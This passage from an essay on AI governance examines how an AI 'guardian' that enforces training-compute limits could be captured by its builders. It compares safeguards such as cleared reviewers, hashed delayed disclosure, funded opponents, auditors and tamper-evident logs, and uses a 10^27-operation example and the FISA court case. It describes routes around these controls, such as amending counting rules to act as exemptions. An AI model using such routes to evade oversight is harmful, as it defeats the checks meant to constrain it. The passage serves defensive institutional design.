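For the rest, independent people with security clearances could examine the list. They can object before a decision does harm, and such reviewers did useful work on the National Research Council's encryption study. But a small group that hears only one side may accept a bad interpretation. From 2006, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly approved the collection of records on most Americans' phone calls. The law covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the government persuaded the judges that nearly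 all phone records could qualify. No opposing lawyer took part. The working definition of "relevant" was secret even though the statute was public, which makes the case a close human parallel to quiet redirection.

The public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise it, and Congress ended it the next month. Congress also provided for security-cleared outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases, though the judges may decline to appoint one. It also required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release.

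Delayed disclosure, the alternative, eventually lets everyone check a decision, but it may come too late if the benefit is quick and permanent. If the builders need 100 days to train a model and the listing body reveals its reasons after a year, the rival learns of the favour 265 days after the run ends. Officials may also keep extending the delay. American patent officials can order an invention kept secret for a year at a time, and in recent years more than 5,000 of these orders have been in force at once.

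Cleared reviewers are better than delayed disclosure at preventing immediate harm, but delayed disclosure gives them a reason to review honestly, so a listing body could use both. On the day it adopted a secret item, it would publish the item's hash and show the full text to reviewers, including a funded opponent. When it later released the text, anyone could check it against the hash. If the information was still dangerous, an independent court would have to approve each extension of secrecy.

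### The 10^27 example with all the safeguards in place

The guardian has stopped the rival's run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations, and the builders want to do a run of their own of 3 × 10^27. They could seek a narrower counting rule, a higher limit of 4 × 10^27 or a licence for "safety research".

| Safeguard | Narrower counting rule | Higher limit | "Safety research" licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | Builders lose their vote but can still persuade the listing body | Same | A different body reads both laboratories' applications |
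| Published reasons and appeals | Rival can challenge the omission of two thirds of the builders' operations | Rival can challenge the timing | Rival can demand the same treatment |
| Expiring exemptions | No effect | No effect | Limits the licence, unless the run finishes first |
| Ban on exemptions for builders | No effect if it covers only licences | No effect if it covers only licences | Closes this route |
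| Funded opponent | Can contest the change | Can contest the change | Can contest the licence |
| Independent staff | Can test whether the omitted operations add capability | Can test whether larger runs are safe | Can compare the two runs' risks |
| Cooling-off periods | Weaken officials' motive to help | Same | Same |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Can find the builders' full total | Can find evidence withheld from the listing body | Can check whether the work is really safety research |
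| Tamper-evident log | Reveals the change and its date | Prevents backdating | Reveals the licence |

Only the ban closes a route completely, and the builders could get around it by changing the counting rule. To prevent this, the ban could also cover amendments that act as exemptions. Before any amendment took effect, the guardian would apply the old and new rules to every planned run and publish the differences. Here, the new counting rule would free the builders' run but not the rival's. The builders would therefore have to keep using the old rule, even if the new one was reasonable for everyone else. The ban would also have to cover runs that the builders announced soon after the amendment, or they would hide their plans until it had passed.

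The higher limit would allow both runs, so this comparison would reveal no double standard. But the rival would still have to start over. The guardian could reduce that loss by storing the partly trained model instead of deleting it, so the rival could resume training. A notice period before any higher limit took effect would give the rival time to reassemble its staff and computers. The builders could then benefit from an honest correction to an outdated limit without getting a head start.

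The number of safeguards matters less than whether they fail for different reasons. Five safeguards that each caught half of all capture attempts would together miss one attempt in 32 if they failed independently. They might miss 16 in 32 if the reviewers, staff, auditors and funded opponents all shared the builders' outlook.

Comparing old and new rules also cannot protect the guardian's first threat definition, because it has no earlier version. If the builders wrote the narrower counting rule into that first definition, outsiders would have to challenge it while the builders still needed the outsiders' consent, money or computers to switch the guardian on.
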